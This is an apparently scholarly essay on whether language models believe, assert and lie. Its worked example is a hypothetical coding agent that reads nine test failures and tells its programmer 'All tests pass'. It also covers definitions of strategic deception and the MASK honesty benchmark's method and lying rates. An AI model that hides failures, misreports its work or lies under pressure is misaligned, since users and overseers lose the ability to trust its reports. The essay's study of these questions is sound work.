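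Training the agent to make its conclusions and assessments agree isn't safe either, since it might learn to approve whatever it concludes. Agolli proposes that the agent treat a bad assessment as a reason to check again or delay acting. The argument is about beliefs, but it applies just as well to belief-like representations, because coherence is one of the criteria for them. A developer who trained a model to score better on coherence could make its states seem more belief-like while making them less accurate.

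### Talk of a model's confidence

Researchers often write, without any qualifier, that a model is 75% confident of something. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean this literally. Researchers ascribe confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which suggests that "confidence" is not just shorthand for the probability that a model gives to the next token.

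Researchers might instead only want useful numbers, such as a score of 80% for claims that turn out true 80% of the time. Keeling and Street reject this reading because researchers say they want models to be honest about their uncertainty. Some also warn that a model could produce such numbers just by imitating a person who does. This worry makes sense only if giving the right number is different from having that degree of confidence.

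A researcher who speaks literally of a model's confidence therefore assumes that the model has mental states, that these help explain what it writes, and that they are the same kind of state as human confidence, though produced by a computer rather than a brain. Keeling and Street call states that only resemble human confidence "schmedences" and say that researchers don't mean those. If models have no confidence in the human sense, every literal statement about their confidence is false, even when it rests on careful measurement. In 2024, Keeling and Street thought the evidence was inconclusive on whether models have such confidence.

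Speaking literally also makes measurement harder. One method is to ask a model the same question 100 times and count how often it gives each answer. But the count depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the likeliest tokens. If a question has just two possible one-word answers, the probability of the favoured one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where d is the difference between the scores that the network gives the two answers and T is the temperature. With d = 1, the model gives the favoured answer 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. If confidence is a real state of the model, a user can't change it by adjusting a setting, so at most one of these figures can be right. Keeling and Street consider using the temperature from training, which is usually 1, but other details of how the program picks tokens also distort the count.

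Hofweber and colleagues avoid counting by using the model's probabilities directly. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and define the model's degree of confidence in p as

cr(p) = a / (a + d),

where a is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and d is now the total probability of all the ways of saying no. If a is 0.6 and d is 0.2, with the rest going to evasive replies, the result is 0.75. They present this as the strength of a belief, on the assumption that the model has beliefs. Keeling and Street doubt that such an inference is sound, because the probabilities are for words, while confidence is an attitude to a claim.

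A researcher who ascribed only a degree of quasi-belief could use either number without settling this. She would have to state the temperature and check that the number predicted the model's other answers, as Smolin and Wilder did with theirs. She couldn't claim to have measured how sure the model really was.

### When "quasi" comes to mean "not"

Someone who says that a model quasi-believes something may be leaving open whether the model really believes it, or may mean that it doesn't. Chalmers intends the neutral sense, as his phrase "at least quasi-agents" shows. The claim that the model doesn't really believe it may well be true, but the definition of quasi-belief doesn't establish this, so it needs a separate argument.

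The neutral sense of "quasi-belief" is hard to maintain, partly because of ordinary English usage. The prefix "quasi-" usually implies that the thing described is not the real thing, as a quasi-judicial body is usually not a court. The choice of a weaker term also matters. If a child says she has done some of her homework, her parents will assume she hasn't done all of it, since she would have said so. In the same way, choosing "quasi-belief" instead of "belief" suggests that "belief" would have been wrong.

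Some writers already treat the quasi- labels as ruling out real mental states. DeVita first reports that Chalmers is neutral about how quasi-states relate to the states of living things, but then writes that a system with a quasi-attitude behaves in an attitude-like way while "lacking the accompanying cognition, phenomenology, or mental content". Chalmers doesn't make that claim about what goes on inside the system. Congdon writes that philosophers must find out whether a model has "a quasi-belief or an actual belief", as though it couldn't have both. Chalmers's remark that quasi-beliefs need not involve any mental states is easy to misremember as the claim that they don't involve any.

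DeVita's main complaint about quasi-beliefs partly depends on this slip. He calls explanations that use them hollow, because an AI system might have rich internal states that someone using the term would miss. The term doesn't describe those states, but using it doesn't rule them out. The colleague who says that the assistant quasi-believes the machine runs Linux can still look inside the network.

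Saying "at least quasi-believes" is clumsy, but it would prevent most of the confusion. It also helps to remember that people have quasi-beliefs too. A speaker who would find it insulting to hear that her doctor quasi-believes in vaccines probably uses the word to mean "doesn't really believe".

### The disappearing asterisk

Schwitzgebel expects belief* to drift the other way, toward the ordinary sense of belief. He thinks even people convinced that robots have no feelings, and therefore no literal beliefs, will find the asterisk hard to keep up. It also spreads to other words, since a robot that believes* the pills are in the drawer will tell* the nurse so and remember* putting them there. People will find it easier to use the familiar words loosely, until the new use stops seeming like an analogy. Asking whether the robot *really* believes the pills are in the drawer will then sound like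 a philosopher's quibble.

Something similar happens in technical writing. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a behavioural notion of "acceptance" from Ward and colleagues, distinct from Bratman's, to avoid claims about AI systems' minds. To accept a claim in this sense is to act as though it were certainly true. Yet the definition already refers to what an agent "believes", and the same short passage explains how to test an algorithm's beliefs by changing its inputs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The test is sensible, but someone who reads only that explanation will think the paper has taken a position on whether algorithms believe things.

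A writer can state at the start that "belief" will mean quasi-belief or belief* throughout. This makes for much better prose, but readers who see only a quoted sentence will miss the definition.

Schwitzgebel also argues for a shared word. In his example, Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, whose mind is built differently, only "schmelieves" it. He calls what they have in common "lululieving". Someone meeting a stranger wouldn't know whether the stranger believed or schmelieved things, but could safely say what the stranger lululieved, which would be enough for most purposes. So people would come to use "lululieve" nearly all the time, and Schwitzgebel concludes that this is what they meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

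The same argument is harder to apply to machines, because Trina and Jordan have the same feelings, while a person and a chatbot may not. People and chatbots may both believe* that Paris is the capital of France, and a single word for what they share is convenient. But Schwitzgebel thinks that feelings are a large part of why we care what others believe. A nurse who wants to find the pills can ignore the difference, but someone whose companion robot remembers* her birthday may want to know whether it is pleased. Schwitzgebel accepts this and predicts that people will go on arguing about robot consciousness using other words.

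We can apply the shared word to strangers because they are human, and we know roughly how humans behave. If a woman at a party says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, we can be fairly sure that twenty minutes of philosophy won't persuade her that it is Barcelona. Sokol and colleagues found that we can't safely assume the same of chatbots. Using one word for both could lead people to expect chatbots to hold their answers as firmly as people do. That alone may be reason to keep the asterisk, at least where someone is relying on the chatbot under pressure.

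### If interpretationism is true

Even a speaker who keeps the prefix and uses it carefully may turn out to be talking about belief. The argument is short:

1. A system quasi-believes a claim if and only if it is behaviourally interpretable as believing it, under an appropriate scheme.
2. A system believes a claim if and only if it is behaviourally interpretable as believing it, under an appropriate scheme.
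3. So a system quasi-believes a claim if and only if it believes it.

The first step is Chalmers's definition, so nobody can dispute it. The second is interpretationism.

Goldstein and Lederman accept something very close to the second step. On their view, which they call objective interpretationism, psychology is like geology. Tectonic plates exist if the best explanation of the geological evidence includes them, and nobody thinks this makes them only "as if" objects. Similarly, if the best explanation of a chatbot's behaviour includes beliefs, the chatbot has beliefs, whether or not it has structured representations inside.

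*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives a more cautious version in reply to a critic who says that AI systems are just mechanisms and that belief talk is a useful heuristic for them. It argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. This doesn't establish the second step, because good evidence can mislead. Interpretationists may also want to qualify the step, and *AI Wellbeing* notes that difficult cases could motivate them to add further conditions. If one of these ruled out the enormous table of stored replies, the table would quasi-believe that Paris is the capital of France without believing it, and the argument would fail.

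DeVita rejects the second step. He holds that an interpretation is true only if its target has the mental states that the interpreter ascribes to it. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, may only be processing data about positions, even if we can interpret it as knowing how to play chess. He also argues that people evolved the ability to infer mental states by dealing with other people, whose brains are like their own, so a chatbot's fluent replies may lead them to ascribe mental states it doesn't have.

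The tendency to ascribe mental states does misfire. People see faces in electrical sockets, which is no evidence that sockets have moods. But interpretationists don't count a system as having beliefs just because people feel inclined to ascribe them. The ascriptions must help predict and explain what the system does. Treating the socket as surprised doesn't help predict anything, whereas ascribing a degree of belief to a capable model helps predict many of its other answers. DeVita can still insist that true belief takes something more, but interpretationists deny that, so the argument from evolution doesn't decide between them.

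DeVita would prefer to describe AI systems without psychological words. In his proposal, a system that draws on its stored information to answer a query is in a "K-state" if it gives a single true answer, and in a "B-state" if it attaches a degree of certainty to its answer. A "D-state" involves ranking possible answers by how well they serve a goal. These labels are neutral, although the letters presumably stand for knowledge, belief and desire. However, each label only describes how a system handles one query. The colleague who said the assistant thought it was dealing with Linux could predict which scheduler it would suggest next. To make the same prediction from B-states, DeVita would need rules connecting one query to the next, and the rules we already have for this are the ones for belief and desire.

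Both sides may be right about different things. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that the beliefs people ascribe to each other in everyday life are distinct from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. He suggests that interpretationism is an attractive account of the everyday kind. If so, the argument would show at most that the assistant has an everyday belief that the machine runs Linux. Whether it also has one of these inner states would remain an open question, and DeVita's doubts about Deep Blue seem to be mainly about that question.

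A speaker can still use "quasi-belief" neutrally, just as astronomers could correctly describe the position of the morning star before they knew that it was Venus. But if interpretationism is true, anyone who says that the assistant *only* quasi-believes contradicts herself.

### Does "behaviour" need a prefix too?

A final worry is that the definition of quasi-belief isn't neutral, because it mentions behaviour. The words we use for what people do, such as "answer", "warn" and "refuse", already imply that the person has something in mind. If a chatbot doesn't literally answer questions, the definition should say that it quasi-answers them. We would then have to define quasi-answering, and that definition might well include another word that needs "quasi-" in front of it.

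*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* supports the strongest form of this worry. It argues that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. On this view, the assistant's output "Your machine runs Linux" has no literal meaning, so an interpreter who starts from what the assistant *said* about the machine assumes too much.

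But she can instead start with facts that imply nothing about a mind, such as that the program produced certain characters after receiving certain others, or that a file has disappeared from the disk. Davidson's interpreter is in much the same position with a speaker of an unknown language. He starts with only the sounds the speaker makes and the circumstances in which she makes them, and he works out her meanings and beliefs together. Assigning meanings to the assistant's text is likewise part of the interpretation scheme, and the text itself needs no prefix.

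Schwitzgebel deliberately words his conditions for belief* in terms of the "text strings" that a model would output. Instead of saying that the model admits ignorance, he refers to text that a reader would naturally interpret as an admission of ignorance if a human had written it. Someone could accept these conditions and still hold that the model never admits anything.

This ends the regress but leaves open which strings count as behaviour. Many models write some reasoning before they reply, and users often don't see it. The model produced that text, so it could count as behaviour, but it is also part of the process that leads to the reply. Suppose the assistant's hidden reasoning mentions that the machine runs Windows, and its reply contains only Linux commands. If the reasoning counts, the assistant may have quasi-believed all along that the commands would fail. If only the reply counts,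 the error looks like an honest mistake.

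## Can a quasi-believer quasi-lie?

It is hard to say whether the assistant lied, even if it quasi-believed that its Linux commands would fail, partly because sending someone a script isn't the same as telling them something. A coding agent gives a clearer case. A programmer asks it to fix a bug and test the result. The agent changes the code, runs 212 tests, and reads a log that records nine failures. It then tells the programmer that all tests pass.

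### What is a lie?

On the traditional definition, a person lies by saying something she believes to be false in order to deceive someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* says that there is no universally accepted definition, and that the one in the Oxford English Dictionary, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive", has numerous problems. For example, it excludes lies that turn out to be true. If Ana tells a rival that the shop is shut, thinking that it is open, she has lied even if the owner has in fact closed early.

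Lying also differs from deceiving. On the traditional definition of deception, which Thormann takes as his model, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. If the rival doesn't believe Ana, she has lied without deceiving him. She could also deceive him without lying, by switching off the shop's lights as he comes round the corner.

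Philosophers since Augustine have included an intention to deceive in the definition of lying, but many now leave it out. Suppose a company's treasurer denies in court that he made a payment, just after everyone has watched a video of him making it. He doesn't expect anyone to believe him and only wants his denial on the record. Many people would still call it a lie. *Lying and Deception* argues that cases like this don't justify dropping the intention. It disputes much of the evidence that these speakers don't intend to deceive, and argues that we need the intention to explain some of the moral features of lying.

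### Building a quasi-lie

There is no standard definition of a quasi-lie, but Chalmers's vocabulary suggests one. A system quasi-lies if it quasi-asserts something it quasi-believes to be false. A stricter definition also requires that it quasi-intend to deceive its audience.

Replacing belief with quasi-belief causes the least trouble, though it makes the evidence harder to interpret. We normally ascribe quasi-beliefs to a system largely because of what it says, but in a quasi-lie the rest of its behaviour has to outweigh what it says. Suppose that before writing to the programmer, the agent opened the nine failing tests, tried twice to repair the code, and listed the nine in a notes file for whoever takes over the work. The quasi-belief that nine tests fail explains all of this behaviour, none of which fits a quasi-belief that all the tests pass.

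Intention is more than desire because it includes a commitment to act. Thormann suggests that a g-intention could be a g-desire with no stronger g-desire against it, and we can define quasi-intention the same way. We also have to separate the agent's aims from side effects, since it may quasi-desire only to finish the task, with the programmer's false belief as a by-product. The programmer could test this by replying, "I thought I saw some failures." If the agent answers that those came from an old run, it is working to preserve the false belief, but if it admits the failures at once, we have much less reason to ascribe an intention to deceive.

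The programmer is a person, so his side of the definition needs no prefix. What he acquires is an ordinary false belief.

All the parts of a quasi-lie must also belong to the same interpretation. Two accounts might fit the agent's behaviour equally well. In one, it misread the log and wants to help, while in the other, it read the log correctly and wants to hide the result. Combining the accurate reading from one account with the helpful message from the other would describe an agent that neither account supports. If we count only the quasi-beliefs that all appropriate interpretations share, this agent hasn't quasi-lied, although further evidence might show that it did.

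### The test log under three terms

The notes and the attempted repairs are enough to ascribe a quasi-belief that nine tests fail. It is less clear that the agent believes* this, because Schwitzgebel's conditions include answering direct questions correctly, and the agent has just told the programmer the opposite. That answer needn't rule out belief*. Joe, who hides his beer from a guest, still believes there is beer in the fridge, and the agent could likewise believe* that the tests fail if it acknowledged the failures to everyone except the programmer. But if it also denied them in its notes, to other agents and in its later work, it would no longer show the pattern that belief* requires.

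To have a g-belief, the agent needs an internal state whose function is to guide its behaviour according to the test results, and which can combine with different goals. We could give the same agent the same log and ask it to list the defects for an auditor. If it lists all nine failures, it evidently uses the information in the log for one goal in the audit and for another in the message to the programmer. Researchers would still want to find the state inside the network and check that changing it changes the list.

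The same message can also be something other than a quasi-lie:

- The log is long, and the agent reads only the last part, where every test passed. It makes no notes about failures, starts preparing a release, and goes back to repair the code as soon as the programmer points out the problem.
- The programmer is building a tool that sorts status messages and asks for a sample from a careless contractor. The agent writes "All tests pass", although its notes list nine failures.
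- The agent opens the log, but nothing in it affects what the agent does next. It writes "All tests pass" because messages about finished work usually end that way, and it would have written the same after two hundred failures.

| What happened | Quasi-belief about the tests | Quasi-asserts that they pass? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read the failures and hid them | Nine fail | Yes | Quasi-lie |
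| It misread the log | All pass | Yes | Mistake |
| It wrote a sample message | Nine fail | No | Role-play |
| It used a stock phrase | None | Probably | Indifferent guess |

Replacing belief* or g-belief for quasi-belief changes what counts as evidence for the second column, but the verdicts stay the same.

### Can a machine quasi-assert?

Assertion is the hardest part to replace. To assert something is roughly to present it as true and vouch for it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 remark that our concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that does or doesn't mirror what one believes, so a machine could make assertions only in an impoverished sense.

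If we follow Chalmers's method, a system quasi-asserts something when its behaviour is interpretable as asserting it. Freiman and Miller use a different definition. They count a machine's output as "quasi-testimony" or "quasi-assertion" if its designers built it to produce the output in a way that resembles testimony, and the output conforms to a norm like the one that governs testimony. As Williams and Bayne point out, this definition covers airport announcements and the dates that cameras print on photographs. It may also rule out quasi-lies. If the norm is to say only what is true, a false report that "All tests pass" doesn't conform to it, and so isn't a quasi-assertion. Chalmers's method avoids this result, because a system can be interpretable as asserting something even when it breaks a norm of assertion.

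Williams and Bayne give several reasons to think that a chatbot's behaviour can be interpreted as asserting. Chatbots can defend and explain what they have said, and retract it when someone shows that it is wrong. They also switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Assertion and Belief*. They tested 12 models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert the whole sentence, because asserting that the gate is closed represents the speaker as believing it. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. The models largely recognised that the sentence was odd when a speaker asserted it, but accepted it much more often when she was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment. Reading aloud raised acceptance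 by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. It raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points respectively.

So the models distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it out, which supports treating the contractor's sample message differently from the agent's own. But Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what a speaker could say in various states of mind, and separately what state of mind a speaker must be in to have said something. The two sets of answers didn't match. The team concludes that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The models were also judging what Robin said, and a model could judge Robin correctly and still write "All tests pass" after reading nine failures.

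Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set a stricter standard: an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that models that have only been through pretraining fail the first requirement. Models trained further to be correct may meet it, but still can't be sanctioned because nothing is at stake for them. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It tracks its credibility in a way, and responds to it, but losing credibility isn't bad for the thermometer, and they think the same is true of chatbots.

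Williams and Bayne reply that this shows only that chatbots lack one feature of an asserter. When a toddler is asked about her day and says "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and losing her credibility wouldn't do her much harm. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter and say chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of abilities. A proto-assertion falls short of an assertion, much as toddling falls short of walking, whereas a quasi-assertion may or may not be a real assertion.

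Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that current models can't make quasi-assertions either, if these are supposed to pass on knowledge as human assertions do. Ideally, a person who tells you something takes your goal in the conversation into account and tries to get things right for you, which Almotahari calls "discursive respect". He argues that this respect has to be mutual when a shared project depends on cooperation, so if chatbots had it for us, we would owe it to them. But we don't owe a chatbot an apology for closing the browser tab while it is answering, as we would owe a person for walking away mid-sentence. He concludes that chatbots have neither discursive respect nor a "quasi-respect" that does the same job, and that they pass on knowledge more as animal signals do.

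This argument assumes that we owe something to anything that cooperates with us. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots nothing because discourtesy can't harm them as it harms people. But a system that can't be harmed might still adapt what it says to what its user wants to know, or to what will mislead him. Almotahari could answer that this adaptation wouldn't be respect, but it would still be enough for the user to interpret the system as making assertions and to be misled by them.

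Calling the agent's message a quasi-assertion doesn't make the agent responsible for it, because the definition only concerns how we can interpret the agent's behaviour. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) even treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. On that view, the agent lies only in the sense that a villain in a play does. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot no different in kind from a calculator, only a more convincing prop. The objection seems right in this case, since the programmer isn't pretending when he releases the code.

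### What if the message means nothing?

If *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* is right, the agent hasn't said anything, so it can't have said anything false. Many sentences mean different things depending on what the speaker intends. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or sports equipment. Similarly, "All tests pass" might be about every test in the project or only the tests for the bug. If the nine failures are in another part of the program, the message is false on the first reading and true on the second. The paper argues that a language model has no intention that could settle which reading is right.

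The paper compares a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. Anyone who reads the trail as a sentence is pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. The paper calls the meaning that comes from this pretence "ersatz meaning".

Millière and Buckner's objection about the redescription fallacy applies to the part of this argument that rests on how developers train models. Even if the argument succeeds, a quasi-lie is still possible, because the interpretation scheme also assigns meanings to a system's outputs. But if the agent wrote in its notes that nine tests fail "in the payments code, unrelated to the bug", its message is more plausibly read as being about the tests for the bug. The message would then be misleading but not a quasi-lie.

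The paper instead recommends choosing the interpretation most likely to increase the reader's knowledge. If a chatbot mentions bats when asked which mammals can fly, it makes sense to assume that it means the animals. But this rule steers readers towards interpretations on which the output is true, so it is a poor way to look for lies. Someone investigating the chatbot would do better to choose the interpretation that best predicts what else it does.

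### Thormann's definition of strategic deception

Thormann avoids the dispute about assertion by defining deception instead of lying. On his definition, a system strategically deceives someone about a claim p if and only if:

1. its behaviour causes the other party to g-believe p, which is false, or stops them from coming to g-believe that p is false;
2. it g-believes that p is false;
3. it g-desires that they g-believe p, or that they not g-believe that p is false;
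4. it g-believes that its behaviour will make them g-believe p;
5. these g-attitudes cause the behaviour in the way that it is their function to do.

He describes the other party as having g-beliefs so that the definition also applies when one AI system or animal deceives another. If the victim is human, ordinary beliefs are enough. If the programmer doesn't believe the message, the agent has only attempted strategic deception. The agent could also meet the definition without saying anything false, for example by reporting that the 203 tests it lists have passed and hoping that the programmer doesn't count them.

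The requirement that a deceiver have g-beliefs about someone else's g-beliefs rules out many systems. A thermostat can g-believe that the room is at 18 degrees, but it can't deceive because it has no g-beliefs about what anyone thinks. A program trained on a single game that involves bluffing might qualify as a deceiver, but only within that game.

Thormann thinks a definition that ignores a system's belief-like states will count some honest mistakes as deception. He discusses proposals by Christian Tarsney and Leonard Dung. Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move its audience further from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Dung thinks a system has a minimal capacity to deceive if it can cause false beliefs and does so because those beliefs serve its goals. He uses "goals" loosely, for whatever helps to explain or predict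 the system's behaviour. Thormann acknowledges that neither offers a full definition of deception, and that Dung thinks beliefs matter more where a system has them.

Thormann's main counterexample is Mary, whose phone shows Tuesday when it is Monday. She believes it and tells her friend John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He makes fun of her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe her. Mary has moved John further from the truth, and his false belief serves her goal of not being mocked, but she has made a mistake, not deceived him. Thormann's example for language models is a chatbot that has wrongly learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user so and links to a forum post as evidence. If the chatbot g-believes what it says, it isn't strategically deceiving anyone.

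These cases are good reasons to include a belief-like state in the definition, but they don't show that the state has to be internal. A definition that uses quasi-beliefs also handles Mary's case correctly, because she was hurrying to the seminar. Thormann also favors an internal state because a skilled deceiver may behave just like an honest system in every test people think to run. Under his definition, researchers would look inside the network for a representation of what the user will come to believe, and check whether it helps cause the message. He reports that Zhu and colleagues could read story characters' beliefs from a model's internal activity, but thinks it is still unclear whether such states drive a model's own deceptive answers.

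Thormann also argues that strategic deception is more dangerous than other ways of causing false beliefs. An opossum that plays dead whenever it is frightened can fool a predator, but it can't adapt the trick to a particular one. An agent with g-beliefs about the programmer could tell him that all the tests pass if he never reads logs, and that the failures are old if he does. Tarsney answers that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. Thormann agrees, but expects his definition to be more useful for identifying which systems can do such things.

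### Can a vacuum cleaner quasi-lie?

If even a vacuum cleaner has quasi-beliefs, it may be able to quasi-lie too. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner finds the bedroom door shut and marks the room on its map as not cleaned, then returns to its dock and displays "Cleaning complete". On the looser definition, it has apparently quasi-asserted something that it quasi-believes to be false, but hardly anyone would think this was like a lie.

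The stricter definition gives a better answer. The screen shows the message whenever the machine docks, and nothing the machine does depends on what its owner thinks, so we have no reason to say that it quasi-intends to deceive her. If the manufacturer chose the message to hide missed rooms from customers, then the manufacturer is deceiving them.

This is a reason to require quasi-intent for machines even if human lies don't require intent. The drawback is that an agent that keeps writing "All tests pass" to a programmer who plainly has the log open would no longer count as quasi-lying, although the treasurer in court would count as lying. But without the requirement, every badly worded status message would count as a quasi-lie.

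### Lying or bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying, in which a speaker knows the truth and wants people to believe something else, from bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether what they say is true. A politician might bullshit, for example, just to sound competent. Landes (2025) argues in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that language models bullshit, because they only predict likely words and so nothing in them could care whether an answer is right. Almotahari thinks even this description may credit them with too much, because human bullshitters at least understand how the truth ought to govern what people say.

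Millière and Buckner's objection applies to Landes's argument too, since a system that predicts words may also keep track of facts. The agent that used a stock phrase after ignoring the log was bullshitting, but the agent that listed nine failures in its notes was not indifferent to the results.

The model may still have been indifferent to whether its message was true. Perhaps it quasi-desired only that the programmer approve of its work, and would have written something true just as readily if that had pleased him as much. In that case, it said something it quasi-believed to be false without aiming to give him a false belief. This is a quasi-lie on the looser definition and bullshit on the stricter one. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people could plausibly produce systems like this.

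Landes gives a practical reason to care about the difference. He imagines a friend who wants people to think he is an insomniac and always says he slept less than he did. If the friend claims to have slept three hours, Landes can infer that the friend slept longer. If the friend has no idea how long he slept and is picking a low number, Landes can infer nothing from the claim. Likewise, a programmer who knew that an agent hid failures only in code it had written could learn something from its messages. If the agent wrote the same thing whatever the log showed, the programmer would have to run the tests himself.

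### Does a quasi-lie wrong anyone?

The programmer who releases the broken code may lose customers or his job, so he has certainly been harmed, but whether anyone has wronged him is a separate question. Löhr points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that when you tell a friend the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to her in particular that this is true. If it isn't, she can demand an apology in a way that a stranger can't. The agent can write "I apologise", but it is unclear who owes the programmer anything.

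One answer is that people speak through the machine. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to an eight-year-old girl's request for flour when her father has sent her to buy it. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. Rehak (2025) similarly argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that people should make their claims against the companies that operate AI systems. He says that current systems "can neither lie nor con" because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. He also says that they have no internal state or model of other minds, which is hard to reconcile with what researchers have since read from their activations. But he could give up that claim and still hold the companies responsible.

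The comparison with the father works less well for the message about the tests, because nobody at the company asked the agent to write it. Löhr makes this point with an imaginary home assistant that learns from its owner. If it says that the sun is shining when it isn't, he thinks it would be odd to demand an apology from the manufacturer, which warned customers that the assistant would make mistakes while it learned. He concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that we have no words for what they do when they seem to speak.

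His example relies on a product that changes after the company sells it, but a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during use. A company that sells a coding agent can test how often the agent misreports results, and can warn customers or retrain it. If the company knows the agent hides failures but advertises it as reliable, the company has told an ordinary lie.

Whether the agent has wronged the programmer is a separate question. The looser and stricter definitions of a quasi-lie both describe how it behaves, and neither implies that it could have cared about him or owed him anything. Claiming that it has wronged him requires a further argument, for example that it has interests that make it possible to hold it to account, as Butlin and Viebahn require. Someone who thinks it can't have wronged him can still call its message a quasi-lie and refuse to rely on the next one.

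## Can a quasi-lie be told from a mistake or a performance?

The programmer can't tell from the words "All tests pass" whether the coding agent hid nine failures, misread the log or thought he wanted a sample message. But he can read the agent's notes to see whether it tried to repair the failing code. Researchers measuring how often models lie have to sort thousands of false statements into lies, mistakes and performances, usually without such notes. Several groups have found ways to do this without first settling whether models really believe anything.

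### Asking without pressure first

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a benchmark with 1,500 cases. It tests what a model says when it has no reason to lie, and then gives it a reason. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts this belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true.

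Scale Labs' *MASK*, a web page that ranks models on the 500 cases the researchers kept private, uses the question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Ask the model the question directly, three separate times. If its answers differ, record that it has no belief.
2. Ask two related questions, such as whether any mammoths are alive today. If the answers don't fit the first three, again record no belief.
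3. In a separate conversation, put the model in a situation that favours the false answer. It might be writing to donors on behalf of a zoo that has promised them mammoths.
4. Have another language model read each reply and record which answer it commits to, if any. "Some people say there are mammoths" commits to neither.
5. Compare the pressured answer with the belief. If they contradict each other, count a lie. If the model dodged the question or had no belief, don't.

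This comparison does not depend on whether the zoo really has mammoths. A model that always says it does, including to the donors, is wrong but honest, so MASK can separate lies from mistakes.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten whose rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. No model gave a plainly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, because many of the other replies were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief. The team labelled 150 examples by hand to check the automatic verdicts, which matched the hand labels 86.4% of the time.

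Scores have risen a good deal since then. In Scale Labs' ranking, which scores models by the percentage of cases in which they don't lie, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets about 72% and the best models about 96%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate for that model than for the other Claude models since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt asked it to, the model would write that the Moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the claims were false, but complied because it judged the request to be "low-harm".

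As Scale Labs points out, the honesty score goes up when a model's beliefs are unclear. Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. Its three direct answers will agree a quarter of the time, and both related answers will then fit them a quarter of the time, so it will seem to have a belief in one case out of 16. Its pressured answer will contradict that apparent belief half the time, so it will "lie" in one case out of 32 and score about 97%, slightly better than the best models on the ranking.

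This matters for one of the study's main findings, that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but scored lower on honesty. Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which gave them more chances to lie. That may explain some of the drop in honesty scores, though probably not the differences between models of similar ability.

### What MASK measures

Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether models believe things in the human sense, and define belief by consistent answers. In effect, their MASK benchmark measures quasi-belief. It takes a model's answers to neutral prompts to show what the model thinks, and its answers under pressure to show what it will say when it also has another goal.

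MASK doesn't quite measure belief*, which also has to be relatively stable. A model that gives up a fact whenever a user pressures it may not have the belief*, but MASK would count it as believing the fact and lying about it.

The lies MASK counts are quasi-lies on the looser definition, which doesn't require an intent to deceive. Ren and colleagues wrote cases in which a false reply could mislead somebody, such as a press statement or a grant proposal, but they didn't check whether the model intended to mislead. In about a quarter of the private cases, they didn't check what the model believed either, because the system prompt supplies the facts and they assume the model accepts them.

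### A part to play, or a change of mind

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, examines one of these cases where the prompt supplies the facts. The system prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After an incident, the President arrives and asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, which MASK would count as a lie. But it also narrated its own ramrod posture and steady voice, so it seems to have taken the prompt as a request to write a scene.

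Smith and colleagues then asked several models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models found most of MASK's scenarios unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. The questions themselves may have prompted this suspicion, so the answers don't establish that a model regards a scenario as fiction while it is replying.

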